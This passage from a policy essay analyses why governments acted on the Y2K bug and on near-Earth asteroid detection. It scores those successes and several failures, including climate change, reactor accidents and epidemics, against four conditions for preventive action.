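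Other private organisations applied pressure. Visa prepared to fine banks every month until their card machines accepted cards expiring in 2000. *Comparing Y2K and Climate Change* (Harihareswara, 2019) briefly surveyed research on the popular idea that public panic had forced companies to act. It found that regulators, auditors, insurers and industry groups mattered, as well as media attention.

### What the repairs cost

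Nobody kept a full account of the spending. The main estimates, in billions of dollars, vary widely.

| Source of estimate | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | about 100 | none given |
| John Koskinen | about 100 | about 200 |
| International Data Corporation, a research firm | 134 | 320 |
| Gartner Group, a research and consulting firm | 150 to 225 | none given |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | none given | 500 |

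The Commerce Department's figure, about $365 per American, is probably the best of these for the United States because it drew on several cautious estimates. The federal government's share, roughly $8.5 billion, is more certain. Koskinen reached his world total by assuming that Americans had spent nearly half of it. All the figures include spending on some new equipment that firms would soon have bought anyway.

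The price of repairs fell quickly. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up with United Nations backing and World Bank money, reported that repairs to business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996. Automated tools then cut the price to a few cents, although people had expected a shortage of programmers to push it above $4 by 1998. At three cents a line, the bill for a 500,000-line program would have dropped from at least $500,000 to about $15,000.

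### The case that the effort was excessive

The Australian economist John Quiggin, who had doubted the danger in print before 2000, argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money was wasted. His main evidence is that countries and organisations that did little suffered no serious disruption. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, much of Eastern Europe almost ignored the issue, and many small firms and schools had made no repairs.

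Quiggin thinks that most owners should have repaired only their few critical systems in advance and fixed the rest if they failed, a strategy called "fix on failure". He considers the evidence for this decisive by mid-1999. Many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year without serious trouble. Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

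He attributes the overspending to managers' wish to avoid blame. A manager who argued for waiting might lose a job or a lawsuit if systems failed, and would gain little if they didn't. A manager who overspent could credit the repairs if nothing happened. Koskinen made nearly the same point in defence of the spending, saying in the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that no company head could excuse a major failure by pointing to the money saved.

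### Why unprepared countries escaped

One reply is that countries that made few repairs depended less on computers. Many power and telephone systems in poorer countries still used manual or analogue controls. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were widely used. He adds that countries with older systems should have had more problems.

But Thomas reproduces an estimate that Italians spent $2.5 billion on repairs in 1999 alone, or $97 per telephone line, compared with about $195 in the United States. Telephone lines are only a rough measure of how many computers a country had, but the figures suggest that Italy spent about half as much per computer as the United States that year. Sweden spent the most per line of 50 countries, at $318. These figures weaken Quiggin's claim that only English-speaking countries, with their tradition of lawsuits,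 responded on a large scale.

Late starters also paid less for the same protection. When the work began, nobody knew which machines contained chips that depended on the date. Engineers spent about a year testing lifts before concluding that they were safe, and anyone who started later could skip that work. In early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips to fail, but by the end of the year they expected 0.001 per cent. Koskinen put the number of chips at 30 to 50 billion, so the expected number of failures fell from at least 600 million to at most 500,000.

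Suppliers also passed their repairs on to customers. A software company that corrected a product could send the correction to every customer, including those who had never heard of Y2K. Motorola spent part of its $225 million budget helping its Asian suppliers find faults and supporting paging and radio networks in Italy, according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*.

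Quiggin asks why Australia did not wait and borrow other countries' work, as Italy did. Waiting might have saved Australia money, but not every country could have waited, because someone had to pay for the first tests and tools. The late starters were partly free riding on the early ones, so their good fortune does not show that the early work was unnecessary.

### What would have failed without repairs?

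Tests before 2000 are better evidence than the quiet New Year. Los Angeles County examined thousands of systems and estimated that about 60 per cent would have stopped, including its payroll system. The food company Kraft found far fewer faults. Of the 832 industrial controllers it tested, about 83 used dates and only three or so had a fault. Kraft's results support Quiggin's view that faults in machinery were rare. They also show why testing was expensive, since Kraft had to check all 832 controllers to find the few that needed repair.

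Some failures occurred. The most serious known case involved a computer system that nine British hospitals used to assess the risk of Down's syndrome in pregnancy. From January 2000 it miscalculated the mothers' ages, and more than 150 women received wrong results. Hospitals told some women at high risk that they needed no further tests. The error was discovered only when a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition. Fixing systems only after they fail depends on somebody noticing the failure, and a wrong number is much harder to notice than a stopped machine.

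There were probably more failures than the public heard about. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had reported some there. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reported Bennett's view that many people abroad had kept quiet out of embarrassment. But no country could have hidden a national power failure, so the worst predictions were probably wrong for countries that had made few repairs.

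Another objection to fixing systems only after they failed is that repairs could take years. The federal government's coordinated repairs began in 1995 and continued into mid-1999. A large bank that waited until January 2000 would have faced years of work with its accounts already out of order. Quiggin's inference from 1999 does not rule this out, because many important systems had been repaired by then. Brown and Campbell also note that early errors tended to affect forecasting and scheduling, which an organisation can do without for a while.

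Koskinen, Bennett and Thomas had all staked their reputations on the repairs, and no government properly studied the costs and benefits afterwards. On the available evidence, repairing large financial and administrative systems in advance was necessary, but much of the checking of small firms' computers and simple devices was not. Nobody could reliably tell which work was necessary until the tests were well under way. Quiggin considers the evidence decisive by mid-1999, but Americans had already spent most of their $100 billion by then.

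### The prevention paradox

Successful prevention can make a danger look as if it was never real. This effect, here called the prevention paradox, shaped how many people remember Y2K. Koskinen was already complaining in January 2000 that people doubted the problem because the repairs had worked. An article in The Conversation reports that people who oppose vaccination or deny climate change cite Y2K as proof that experts exaggerate.

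The paradox can also protect a wasteful programme from criticism. If officials treat a disaster as proof that they should have spent more, and the absence of one as proof that they spent well, no outcome can count against them. Supporters and critics of the repairs would both have predicted a quiet New Year, so it could not settle their dispute.

### A deadline, private losses and nothing to give up

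Unlike most dangers, Y2K had a date that everyone knew in advance. The International Y2K Cooperation Center thought the immovable deadline gave the work much of its urgency. Managers could not keep postponing the repairs, and firms that depended on one another had to finish at the same time. The date also meant anyone who ignored the problem would soon be found out. Thomas argues that insecure software remains common partly because no deadline forces anyone to improve it.

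While the deadline was distant, it encouraged delay. Programmers went on writing two-digit dates for years after Bemer's warnings. By the time politicians paid attention, Quiggin says, it was too late for a cheap solution. Putting off the repair of old programs was reasonable, especially as the tools later improved, but adding the same fault to new programs is harder to excuse.

An organization that didn't repair its computers would have suffered most of the harm itself. A bank that made the repairs kept most of the benefit, unlike a country in the earlier example of ten, because it protected its own records and customers. Brown and Campbell argued in November 1999 that this incentive was the main reason to expect most firms to be ready. The exceptions were power and telephone networks, whose failure would have harmed many other people, and regulators watched these more closely.

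The repairs also did not require anyone to give up something valuable. A four-digit year does everything a two-digit year does, and the extra memory it needs had become cheap. Nobody's living depended on two-digit dates, whereas strawberry growers had fought to keep methyl bromide because they relied on it for their income. This helps explain why politics did not obstruct the repairs. Both American parties backed the effort, and in Britain it continued after a change of government.

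### Scoring the four conditions

The scores below compare the year of de Jager's article with the year when the American effort reached full strength.

| Condition | 1993 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid signal | Partly met: specialists understood the fault, but most managers and the public had not noticed it | Met: early failures and clock tests had shown non-experts what could happen |
| Cheap substitute | Met: programmers knew how to correct dates, and owners lost nothing by it | Met: better tools were also cutting the price |
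| Concentrated champion | Not met: individual experts gave warnings but had no power over budgets | Met: Bennett, Koskinen and the financial regulators pressed until the deadline |
| Verifiable fix | Partly met: owners could test their own systems, but few outsiders checked | Met in finance, partly met elsewhere |

Repairs count as a cheap substitute here, despite a bill of $100 billion, because they were clearly worth the money to any organisation that could not run without its computers, even if nobody else made them. General Motors spent about $600 million over several years, but a failure across its factories could have cost far more.

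Verification was strongest in finance. Regulators examined banks, and in 1999 about 500 institutions tested payments with one another across 34 payment systems. The federal government also counted its own repairs individually, and the White House's *11th Quarterly Report* listed 283 of 284 data links with the states as fixed. Elsewhere, customers mostly had to rely on suppliers' assurances. Weak verification did less harm here than it would have done to the ozone treaty, because a firm that lied about its repairs would still have had faulty computers.

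The remedy was available in both 1993 and 1998, so the slow start was not due to the lack of one. Between those years the signal grew clearer and powerful champions appeared, so the stronger response by 1998 is consistent with the four conditions. But the deadline also came five years closer, and Y2K alone is not enough to tell how much of the response was due to that.

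## Why did governments pay to search for dangerous asteroids?

Some asteroids cross Earth's path, and a large one could kill a quarter of the world's people. Nobody knows when the next large one will hit, so the search for them had no deadline, unlike the Y2K repairs. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the asteroids big enough to cause a global disaster, and it succeeded a few years late. In 2005 Congress added a goal for smaller asteroids, which NASA missed by a wide margin. The whole effort has cost a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions of dollars spent on replacing CFCs and repairing computers.

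### From a theory about dinosaurs to a search

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and colleagues proposed that an impact from space had caused the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs about 66 million years ago. *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*, by the astronomer David Morrison (2005), explains why this changed how scientists thought about the danger from impacts today. The object was only 10 to 15 kilometres across, with about a billionth of Earth's mass, yet the dust it threw up darkened the sky for months or years. A much smaller object could therefore ruin harvests worldwide.

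Congress asked NASA to study the danger, and in 1992 a team led by Morrison produced the Spaceguard Survey report. It combined estimates of how often objects of each size strike and how many people they would kill. The greatest danger came from asteroids more than 1 or 2 kilometres across, which strike once or twice in a million years. Averaged over time, they gave each person about a one-in-a-million chance of dying in any year, roughly the risk of dying on a return flight. The report recommended a search because asteroids follow predictable orbits, so astronomers who find one can calculate decades ahead whether it will hit Earth.

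Officials found the subject hard to take seriously, which specialists called the "giggle factor". In July 1994, fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter and threw up plumes 3,000 kilometres high. Scientific American's *Are We Doing Enough to Protect Earth from Asteroids?* describes amateur astronomers watching the scarred planet from the lawn of the Naval Observatory in Washington. Congress asked for a practical plan, and in 1995 a team under the geologist Eugene Shoemaker proposed finding 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids more than 1 kilometre across within ten years. NASA adopted that goal in 1998, eighteen years after Alvarez's paper.

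Morrison's team had already proposed a search two years before the comet made Congress more interested. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, in which political interest rises when a solution is already available.

### Reaching the 1998 goal

The search was inexpensive. Morrison put NASA's spending at about $3 million a year. Telescopes with mirrors about a metre wide photographed the sky, and software picked out the points of light that moved. Amateur astronomers did much of the follow-up work to determine the orbits.

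Astronomers missed the 2008 deadline, but by September 2011 they had found 911 of an estimated 981 asteroids over 1 kilometre, or 93 per cent, according to a review by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy (2013). NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 found and about 50 still to find, or 95 per cent. The count probably fell because astronomers revised the sizes of some asteroids. None of the large asteroids found so far is due to hit Earth in the next century.

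The search made people safer mainly by showing that most of the danger was not there. The US National Research Council estimated that it had cut the long-run average of expected deaths from more than 1,000 a year to 91. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, estimated the cost of each life saved. He assumed total spending of $600 million, a 1 in 5,000 chance of a large impact in a century, 1.9 billion deaths if one occurred, and a 1 in 20 chance that early warning would prevent them:

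$600 million ÷ (1/5,000 × 1/20 × 1.9 billion) ≈ $31,600 per life

The 1 in 20 is a placeholder, but the cost per life saved could be 100 times higher and still be below the roughly $9 million at which US government programmes commonly value a life. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so the cost per American life saved was under $1 million. Few other countries contributed, but at that cost the search was worth paying for even if the United States had to fund it alone.

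### How astronomers know what share they have found

Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids remain undiscovered from how often they observe known ones again. Suppose a telescope observes 100 large asteroids, 90 of which are already in the catalogue. If those 100 are a fair sample, the catalogue contains about 90 per cent of all large asteroids. If it has 900 entries, the total is about 900 ÷ 0.9 = 1,000, so about 100 are undiscovered.

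The sample is seldom entirely fair, because an asteroid that earlier telescopes missed is usually hard for the next one to see as well. It may be dark, or its orbit may rarely bring it into the night sky. Suppose that 80 of the 100 asteroids are easy to see and 76 of those are in the catalogue, which is 95 per cent. The other 20 are hard to see, and only 14 of them are listed, or 70 per cent. Astronomers can simulate which asteroids their telescope would miss. If the simulation shows that hard-to-see asteroids really make up 40 per cent of the population, and not 20, the corrected share is:

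(0.6 × 95%) + (0.4 × 70%) = 85%

NASA's WISE space telescope provided another check in 2010 and 2011, when it scanned the sky in infrared light and detected asteroids by their heat. With this more representative sample, astronomers changed their estimate of the total only slightly, from about 1,000 to 981.

These methods let outsiders check NASA's progress. The catalogues are public, and *Discovery Statistics*, from the European Space Agency (ESA), charts the finds by size. If NASA had exaggerated its progress, other observatories would keep discovering large asteroids missing from the catalogues. Instead, ESA's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) reports that new finds are increasingly small and that undiscovered large objects have become rare.

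### Why NASA missed the 2005 goal

In 2005 Congress required NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. An object that size could devastate a region. By August 2025 NASA had found 11,373 and estimated that 14,000 remained, so it had found about 45 per cent. The Washington Times (2026) reported that NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, put the share at about 40 per cent in February 2026. On either figure, NASA was about halfway to the target more than five years after the deadline.

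The task was much harder than the earlier one because there are more than 25 times as many objects of this size, and a 140-metre asteroid reflects about a fiftieth as much light as a 1-kilometre one at the same distance. Finding them required larger telescopes or one in space, but the project was at first largely unfunded, according to *Existential AI risk* by the economist Judith Chevalier (2025). NASA was getting about $20 million a year when the National Research Council estimated that it needed $50 million a year to reach the goal even by 2030. The law set no penalty for failure, so it was not binding in the sense used for the other cases.

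The case for spending the money was also weaker. Morrison warned that the extended search would cost at least ten times as much and address a risk at least ten times smaller. In 2012 the astronomer Alan Harris calculated that another 16 years of surveys, costing about $1 billion, would reduce expected deaths from 64 a year to 33. That is about $2 million per life, which Harris considered expensive as insurance. It is still good value by the US government's usual standard, but only if lives in every country count, because the cost is nearly $50 million per American life.

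NASA is now building a space telescope to search for asteroids, the Near-Earth Object (NEO) Surveyor. In *The Worst Case*, the philosopher Joel Marks (2022) complains that the project took many years to clear bureaucratic hurdles, although it costs a fraction of the price of one stealth bomber. The telescope will detect asteroids by their heat, so it has to stay cold. NASA (2026) announced on 26 October 2026 that the telescope's sunshade was ready. The shade also carries 864 solar cells to power the spacecraft (Maglione, 2026, *Completato lo scudo solare del telescopio spaziale NEO Surveyor della NASA*). NASA plans to launch the telescope by the end of the decade. Until then, progress depends mainly on telescopes on the ground. ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) lists 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids of all sizes, but discoveries in 2026 were running a few hundred behind the previous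 year's.

### Testing whether a spacecraft can move an asteroid

The simplest way to deflect a dangerous asteroid once it has been found is to hit it with a spacecraft years before it would strike Earth. The impact slightly changes the asteroid's speed, so it crosses Earth's path too early or too late to collide. A difference of about eight minutes is enough, because Earth travels roughly its own width in that time.

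NASA tested whether it could deflect an asteroid on 26 September 2022, in the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART). A spacecraft weighing about 600 kilograms hit Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid 151 metres across, at around 23,000 kilometres an hour. Dimorphos orbits a larger asteroid, so astronomers could measure the effect by timing its orbit. Each orbit took 11 hours and 55 minutes before the impact, and scientists expected DART to shorten it by about 10 minutes. It shortened it by 33, because the recoil from rock blasted off the surface also pushed the asteroid, as Greenwood (2026) explains in *First Images Reveal Results of NASA's Asteroid-Smashing Mission*.

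In November 2026 ESA's Hera spacecraft reached Dimorphos and photographed the damage. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *A crater as big as a stadium has been spotted* (2026) reports that the impact flattened one face into a crater as wide as the asteroid. The impact also left Dimorphos tumbling among a swarm of boulders. Researchers need these details because how hard an impact pushes an asteroid depends on what it is made of, and a solid one might react quite differently.

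### The alarm over asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024 astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid between 40 and 90 metres across, large enough to damage or destroy a city. By mid-February 2025 they estimated that it had a 3.1 per cent chance of hitting Earth in December 2032. A week later that estimate had fallen almost to zero.

The estimated chance that an asteroid will hit Earth often rises before it falls. Early observations leave a long stretch of space in which the asteroid might be when Earth passes. If the stretch is 1 million kilometres long, Earth, which is about 12,700 kilometres wide, covers 1.3 per cent of it. If better observations shorten the stretch to 400,000 kilometres and Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3.2 per cent. Further observations usually shorten it until Earth is outside, and the chance drops to zero.

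The warning system worked. Three groups calculated the orbit independently, a network backed by the United Nations issued an alert, and space agencies discussed what to do. Deflection would have been much less certain, according to Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses*. Simulations suggested that one spacecraft like DART could deflect a 90-metre asteroid by hitting it ten years before the predicted impact, but less than eight years remained. Patrick Michel, Hera's lead scientist, said a mission was feasible but would have left no room for error. The possible impact sites included Lagos and Mumbai but no part of the United States. Because the United States had the most advanced means of deflection, the people in danger might have had to rely on American goodwill.

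### Is the budget too small?

American spending on planetary defence has grown a hundredfold since the search began.

| Period | Approximate US spending per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s | $3 million | Morrison |
| Early 2010s | $20 million | Open Philanthropy |
| Early 2020s | $150 million | Marks |
| 2025 | $300 million | Chevalier |

Much of the growth came after February 2013, when an asteroid about 20 metres across exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured some 1,600 people. There were already people in place to act on the warning. Lindley Johnson had written about planetary defence as an Air Force officer in the 1990s and had run NASA's asteroid programme since leaving the service in 2003. The programme later grew into a Planetary Defense Coordination Office, with Johnson in charge.

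Chevalier used asteroids to test whether governments spend as much on preventing extinction as models like Charles Jones's would justify. She put the yearly chance of an impact that devastates the United States at 2.4 in a million and guessed that spending since 2015 had halved it. Over ten years, that lowers the chance by 12 in a million, equivalent to saving about 4,000 of 340 million Americans. By a generous estimate, the country spent $3 billion, or around $750,000 per life. Jones's benchmark of $7.5 million per life would have justified about $30 billion.

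This calculation overstates the benefit of recent spending. It includes the danger from large asteroids that earlier surveys had shown to be harmless, and it counts the destruction of one American city as the death of everyone in the country. Newberry puts the remaining chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact at about 1 in 120,000 in the next century. Halving that chance for ten years would save the equivalent of about 140 American lives, even if the impact killed everyone, at a cost of more than $20 million per life. Counting people in all countries lowers the cost to about $900,000 per life. The United States may therefore already be spending more than its own safety justifies, while the world as a whole spends too little. Free riding would produce the same pattern. Chevalier found that Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and that other countries spend almost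 nothing.

Spending has been low despite public support. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60 per cent of Americans called asteroid defence a top priority for NASA, and only 9 per cent thought the agency should not do it.

### Does policy neglect the largest objects?

Marks argues that governments have concentrated on asteroids that could destroy a city because these strike most often, and have neglected objects that could end civilisation. Astronomers believe they have found every near-Earth asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs. Comets are harder to find because they spend most of their time far from the Sun. A comet 10 kilometres across might not become visible until it was about as close as Jupiter, and could then reach Earth in less than a year. Building and testing a spacecraft to stop it would take much longer. Only nuclear explosives are powerful enough, so Marks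 wants some ready for launch or already in space.

People usually reply that the yearly probability of a large strike is close to zero. Newberry estimates a 1 in 1.5 million chance that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres across will hit Earth in an average century. Given what the surveys have found, the chance that an asteroid will cause human extinction in the next century is about 1 in 150 million.

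Marks answers that risk depends on the harm as well as the probability, and that extinction would also prevent all future lives. He cites a calculation by the researcher Jason Matheny, who assumed a one-in-a-million chance of an extinction-level impact in a century and a $20 billion defence system. Even if humanity would survive only another 1,000 years without such an impact, the system would cost $4,000 per year of life saved. American health programmes commonly pay up to $100,000 per year of life saved.

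A low probability is therefore not enough to dismiss the danger. But Marks also claims that surveys do not reduce the probability of an impact. This conflicts with his own view that probability measures what people know, because on that view a survey that rules out impacts by large asteroids does lower the probability. His claim is stronger for comets, because surveys cannot rule out comet impacts in the same way.

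The remedy Marks proposes is harder to defend. Nuclear weapons kept ready for launch could contribute to a war through accident or misuse. If they raised the chance of an equally deadly war by more than one in a million per century, they would do more harm than the impacts they were meant to prevent. Marks accepts this danger but argues that any technology able to move a large object would carry it. That is also a reason to be cautious about such technology, whereas better telescopes for spotting comets would not carry the danger.

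### A cheap programme with almost no opponents

The asteroid search threatened no industry and required nobody to change their behaviour, whereas CFC producers and strawberry growers fought controls on chemicals they sold or used. The search's main obstacles were ridicule and competition for money inside NASA, whose main work is science and exploration. Astronomers also wanted the data for their own research, and Harris thought the science was a better reason for further surveys than the protection. The case shows that a small group of experts can win a modest budget for a remote danger, but it is weak evidence that such a group could prevail against companies with a great deal to lose.

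Governments have also done much less to deflect asteroids than to find them. Morrison found that they had spent essentially nothing on deflection by 2005. In 2021 no US agency was specifically responsible for deflecting an asteroid, and in February 2026 there was still no spacecraft ready to do it. Some delay is reasonable, because a search that gives decades of warning leaves time to build a spacecraft, but the warning may be shorter, as with the eight years' notice for 2024 YR4.

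### Scoring the four conditions

The scores cover the decisions to search for large and then for smaller objects.

| Condition | 1998, objects over 1 kilometre | 2005, objects over 140 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid signal | Met: people had watched a comet strike Jupiter, and scientists agreed that Earth faced the same danger | Partly met: experts knew that smaller impacts were more common, but none had hit a populated area in recorded history |
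| Cheap substitute | Met: the search cost about $3 million a year and paid for the United States alone | Partly met: it cost much more and dealt with a smaller risk, so it made better sense if other countries shared the bill |
| Concentrated champion | Met: Morrison, Shoemaker and their allies kept pushing until NASA adopted the goal | Partly met: the same community had standing and motive but could not pay for a new telescope |
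| Verifiable fix | Met for finding asteroids, not met for deflecting them | Met for finding asteroids, not met for deflecting them |

The last score changed in 2022 because NASA's DART spacecraft hit an asteroid, and anyone with a good enough telescope could time the asteroid's new orbit. Deflection is now partly verifiable, but one test does not prove that the method would work on another asteroid.

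The weaker scores in 2005 fit the slower progress that followed. But smaller asteroids are also harder to find, so the counts alone don't show how much the conditions mattered. The funding is better evidence. The National Research Council allowed for that difficulty when it estimated how much money the search needed, and NASA was receiving only about 40 per cent of that amount.

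## Do the four conditions explain success, or only describe it?

The four conditions fit the ozone treaty, the Y2K repairs and the asteroid search fairly well, but they were bound to, because the list was drawn from those same successes. A harder test is whether the conditions were missing in cases where governments did less.

### What the successes share

| | Ozone, 1987 | Ozone, 1990 | Y2K, 1998 | Large asteroids, 1998 |
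|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid signal | Partly met | Met | Met | Met |
| Cheap substitute | Met for the US, partly met elsewhere | Met | Met | Met |
| Concentrated champion | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Verifiable fix | Met | Met | Met in finance, partly met elsewhere | Met for finding, not for deflecting |

In all three cases, the leading country or firm could act without waiting for others, a champion kept pressing for action, and outsiders could check at least part of the remedy. The remaining condition, a vivid signal, was met less consistently. Scientists were still arguing about the cause of the ozone hole in 1987, and the United States banned CFC sprays in 1978 on the basis of theory alone.

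That ban suggests that governments can act without a vivid signal, at least when substitutes cost almost nothing. Gisselquist (2014), in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development*, points out that studying only successes is enough to test whether a condition is necessary, because a success without it counts against the claim. The other three conditions pass this test, but that means little if they are just as common among dangers that governments neglected.

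### How studying only successes misleads

The political scientist Barbara Geddes demonstrated the problem in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Scholars had noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast while their governments kept trade unions weak, and many concluded that repressing workers helped growth. Geddes rated developing countries from 1 (free unions) to 4 (unions banned or wholly controlled) and compared the ratings with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. In East Asia alone, repression seemed to account for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. Across the developing world it accounted for 7 per cent, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly.

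The presence of champions could mislead us in the same way. Determined people have pushed for many causes that governments ignored, but we mostly remember the ones who succeeded.

A condition may also help without being necessary. *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004), an article on this kind of comparison, notes that a foreign military threat may make a revolution more likely without always causing one. To detect such an influence, researchers have to compare how often the outcome occurs with and without the condition, which requires studying failures as well as successes.

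### Climate change and the cost of substitutes

Failures are most useful for identifying causes when they closely resemble a success. If two cases differ in only one respect and only one led to action, that difference is probably at least part of the cause. Ozone depletion is usually compared with climate change. Sunstein lists seven similarities between them, including that the gases stay in the air for decades, no country can prevent the harm alone, and rich countries caused most of the problem.

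The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of 5 per cent below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. The US Senate had approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously, but it voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would exempt developing countries or seriously harm the American economy.

Sunstein attributes the contrast to what Americans expected to pay and gain. An influential estimate by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer put Kyoto's cost to the United States at $325 billion and its benefits to the country at $12 billion, even if every member complied. That is a return of less than four cents per dollar, whereas the EPA had expected about $170 per dollar from the ozone treaty. The benefits were small because Kyoto set no limits for China or India and would have reduced warming by only about 0.03°C by 2100.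 An early Clinton administration analysis projected that the average family's energy bill would rise by $70 to $110 a year, while an industry-funded study put the cost at $2,700 per household. Sunstein considers the industry figure wildly inflated, but it was widely publicized.

The United States also led on ozone but resisted action on climate, while European governments did the reverse. The difference in cost can explain this, but a general American dislike of treaties or regulation cannot. The reversal also suggests that a cheap substitute helps to create champions. DuPont could hope to sell replacements for CFCs, whereas few American companies in the 1990s expected to profit from replacing coal and oil.

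Ozone and climate differed in more than price. Magraw (2008) objected that Sunstein underestimated how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion. Grundmann adds that climate change has no single image as powerful as the ozone hole, and that people disagree even about what would count as solving it. Kyoto also lacked the trade ban that made staying out of the Montreal Protocol costly. But the number of activities is a major reason replacing fossil fuels was expensive. The cost of substitutes therefore remains the most likely main cause of the different outcomes, though the comparison cannot fully separate it from the other differences.

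Later events support this view. Solar and wind power have become much cheaper, and countries have built a lot of both, even though the 2015 Paris Agreement lets each government choose its own target.

### Two reactor accidents

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation and killed nobody, but about 140,000 people fled. American regulators tightened the rules on operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own inspection body. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy, began offering safety reviews to countries that asked for them, but no treaty followed.

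On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and contaminated much of Europe. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months governments had adopted two treaties, one requiring countries to warn others of such accidents and one on helping each other afterwards.

The IAEA existed when both accidents happened, so it cannot explain why only Chernobyl led to treaties. Cross-border harm is a better explanation. The United States could fix the faults behind Three Mile Island on its own, but Chernobyl's radiation fell on countries with no authority over Soviet reactors. The IAEA does help explain how quickly the treaties followed, because the Soviet Union was already a member and the agency had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers.

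The Fukushima accident of 2011 is consistent with this. It received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but did most of its damage in Japan, and governments agreed only on a non-binding plan. Both comparisons are imperfect, because Chernobyl was far deadlier than Three Mile Island, and the most obvious treaties already existed by 2011.

The Chernobyl treaties also required very little of governments. Warning a neighbour takes almost no effort, and the neighbour can use its instruments to catch a government that keeps quiet. Neither treaty made any country close or rebuild a dangerous reactor.

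### Three epidemics

Health authorities contained the 2003 SARS outbreak within four months, and governments then strengthened the international rules on reporting outbreaks. The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014 exposed further weaknesses but produced no new binding agreement. COVID-19 then killed millions of people and disrupted life worldwide. Governments spent more than three years negotiating the Pandemic Agreement, which members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2025. The agreement is legally binding, but the WHO cannot enforce it and the United States stayed out. The negotiators also left open how countries would share dangerous pathogens and the benefits of studying them.

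Better preparation would probably have paid for itself, but sharing scarce vaccines made a government's own citizens wait longer. Wealthy countries bought most of the early supply for themselves. A dispute over whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory added to the mistrust between China and the United States.

The online essay *Y2K* recommends the computer repairs as a model for making AI safe, and gives two reasons they went so much better than the response to COVID-19. A company could set a computer's clock forward to see what would happen if it did nothing, but politicians had no such test for a pandemic. A corrected program also stayed corrected, while the virus kept mutating.

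The table scores these cases by the same standard as the successes.

| Case and remedy | Vivid signal | Cheap substitute | Champion | Verifiable fix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, 1997: cutting emissions | Partly met | Not met | Partly met | Partly met | Targets that the US rejected |
| Three Mile Island, 1979: warning other countries | Partly met | Met | Not met | Met | New American rules, no treaty |
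| Chernobyl, 1986: warning other countries | Met | Met | Met | Met | Two treaties in five months |
| SARS, 2003, and Ebola, 2014: preparing for epidemics | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Stronger reporting rules after SARS, no new treaty after Ebola |
| COVID-19, 2020: preparing for epidemics | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | A treaty without enforcement |

Some of these scores are debatable. Europe championed emission cuts, but opponents were about as strong. Air measurements are a rougher check on national carbon emissions than on CFC emissions, because carbon also moves in and out of the air naturally. The WHO has standing but little power, and nobody can fully test preparations before an outbreak.

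The four conditions predict the extremes well, since Chernobyl meets all of them and led to treaties fastest. They predict less well for epidemics. COVID-19 scores no better than SARS or Ebola, yet only COVID-19 led to a new treaty, probably because it did much more damage, and the scores do not measure the size of a shock.

### Larger tests of signals and inspections

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of shocks on a much larger sample. It compared floods, storms and other natural disasters in 85 countries between 2007 and 2011 with later changes in those countries' policies for reducing disaster risk. Countries with unusually frequent or severe disasters improved their policies no more than the rest, and if anything slightly less. Chile and Japan both suffered exceptional losses, but Chile reported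 one of the largest improvements and Japan almost none. The evidence is limited because governments rated their own policies, and because floods are a familiar danger, whereas a warning shot may reveal a new one. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that shocks usually lead to prevention.

Weapons treaties offer a similar test of how much verification matters. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five international security arrangements for lessons about AI. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. The United States rejected one verification proposal because it might have revealed companies' secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, but Syria used chemical weapons while a member. Countries will therefore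 sign a ban that nobody can check, but the ban may not restrain a government determined to cheat. Inspections make cheating easier to expose but do not always prevent it.

### What the four conditions leave out

Another list, meant to explain when warning shots lead to international agreements, has five conditions: existing institutions, clear attribution, cross-border harm, political alignment and available solutions. Clear attribution is already part of a vivid signal. An available solution resembles a cheap substitute, but the Kyoto Protocol shows that an available solution can still cost too much. The list does not include verification as a separate condition.

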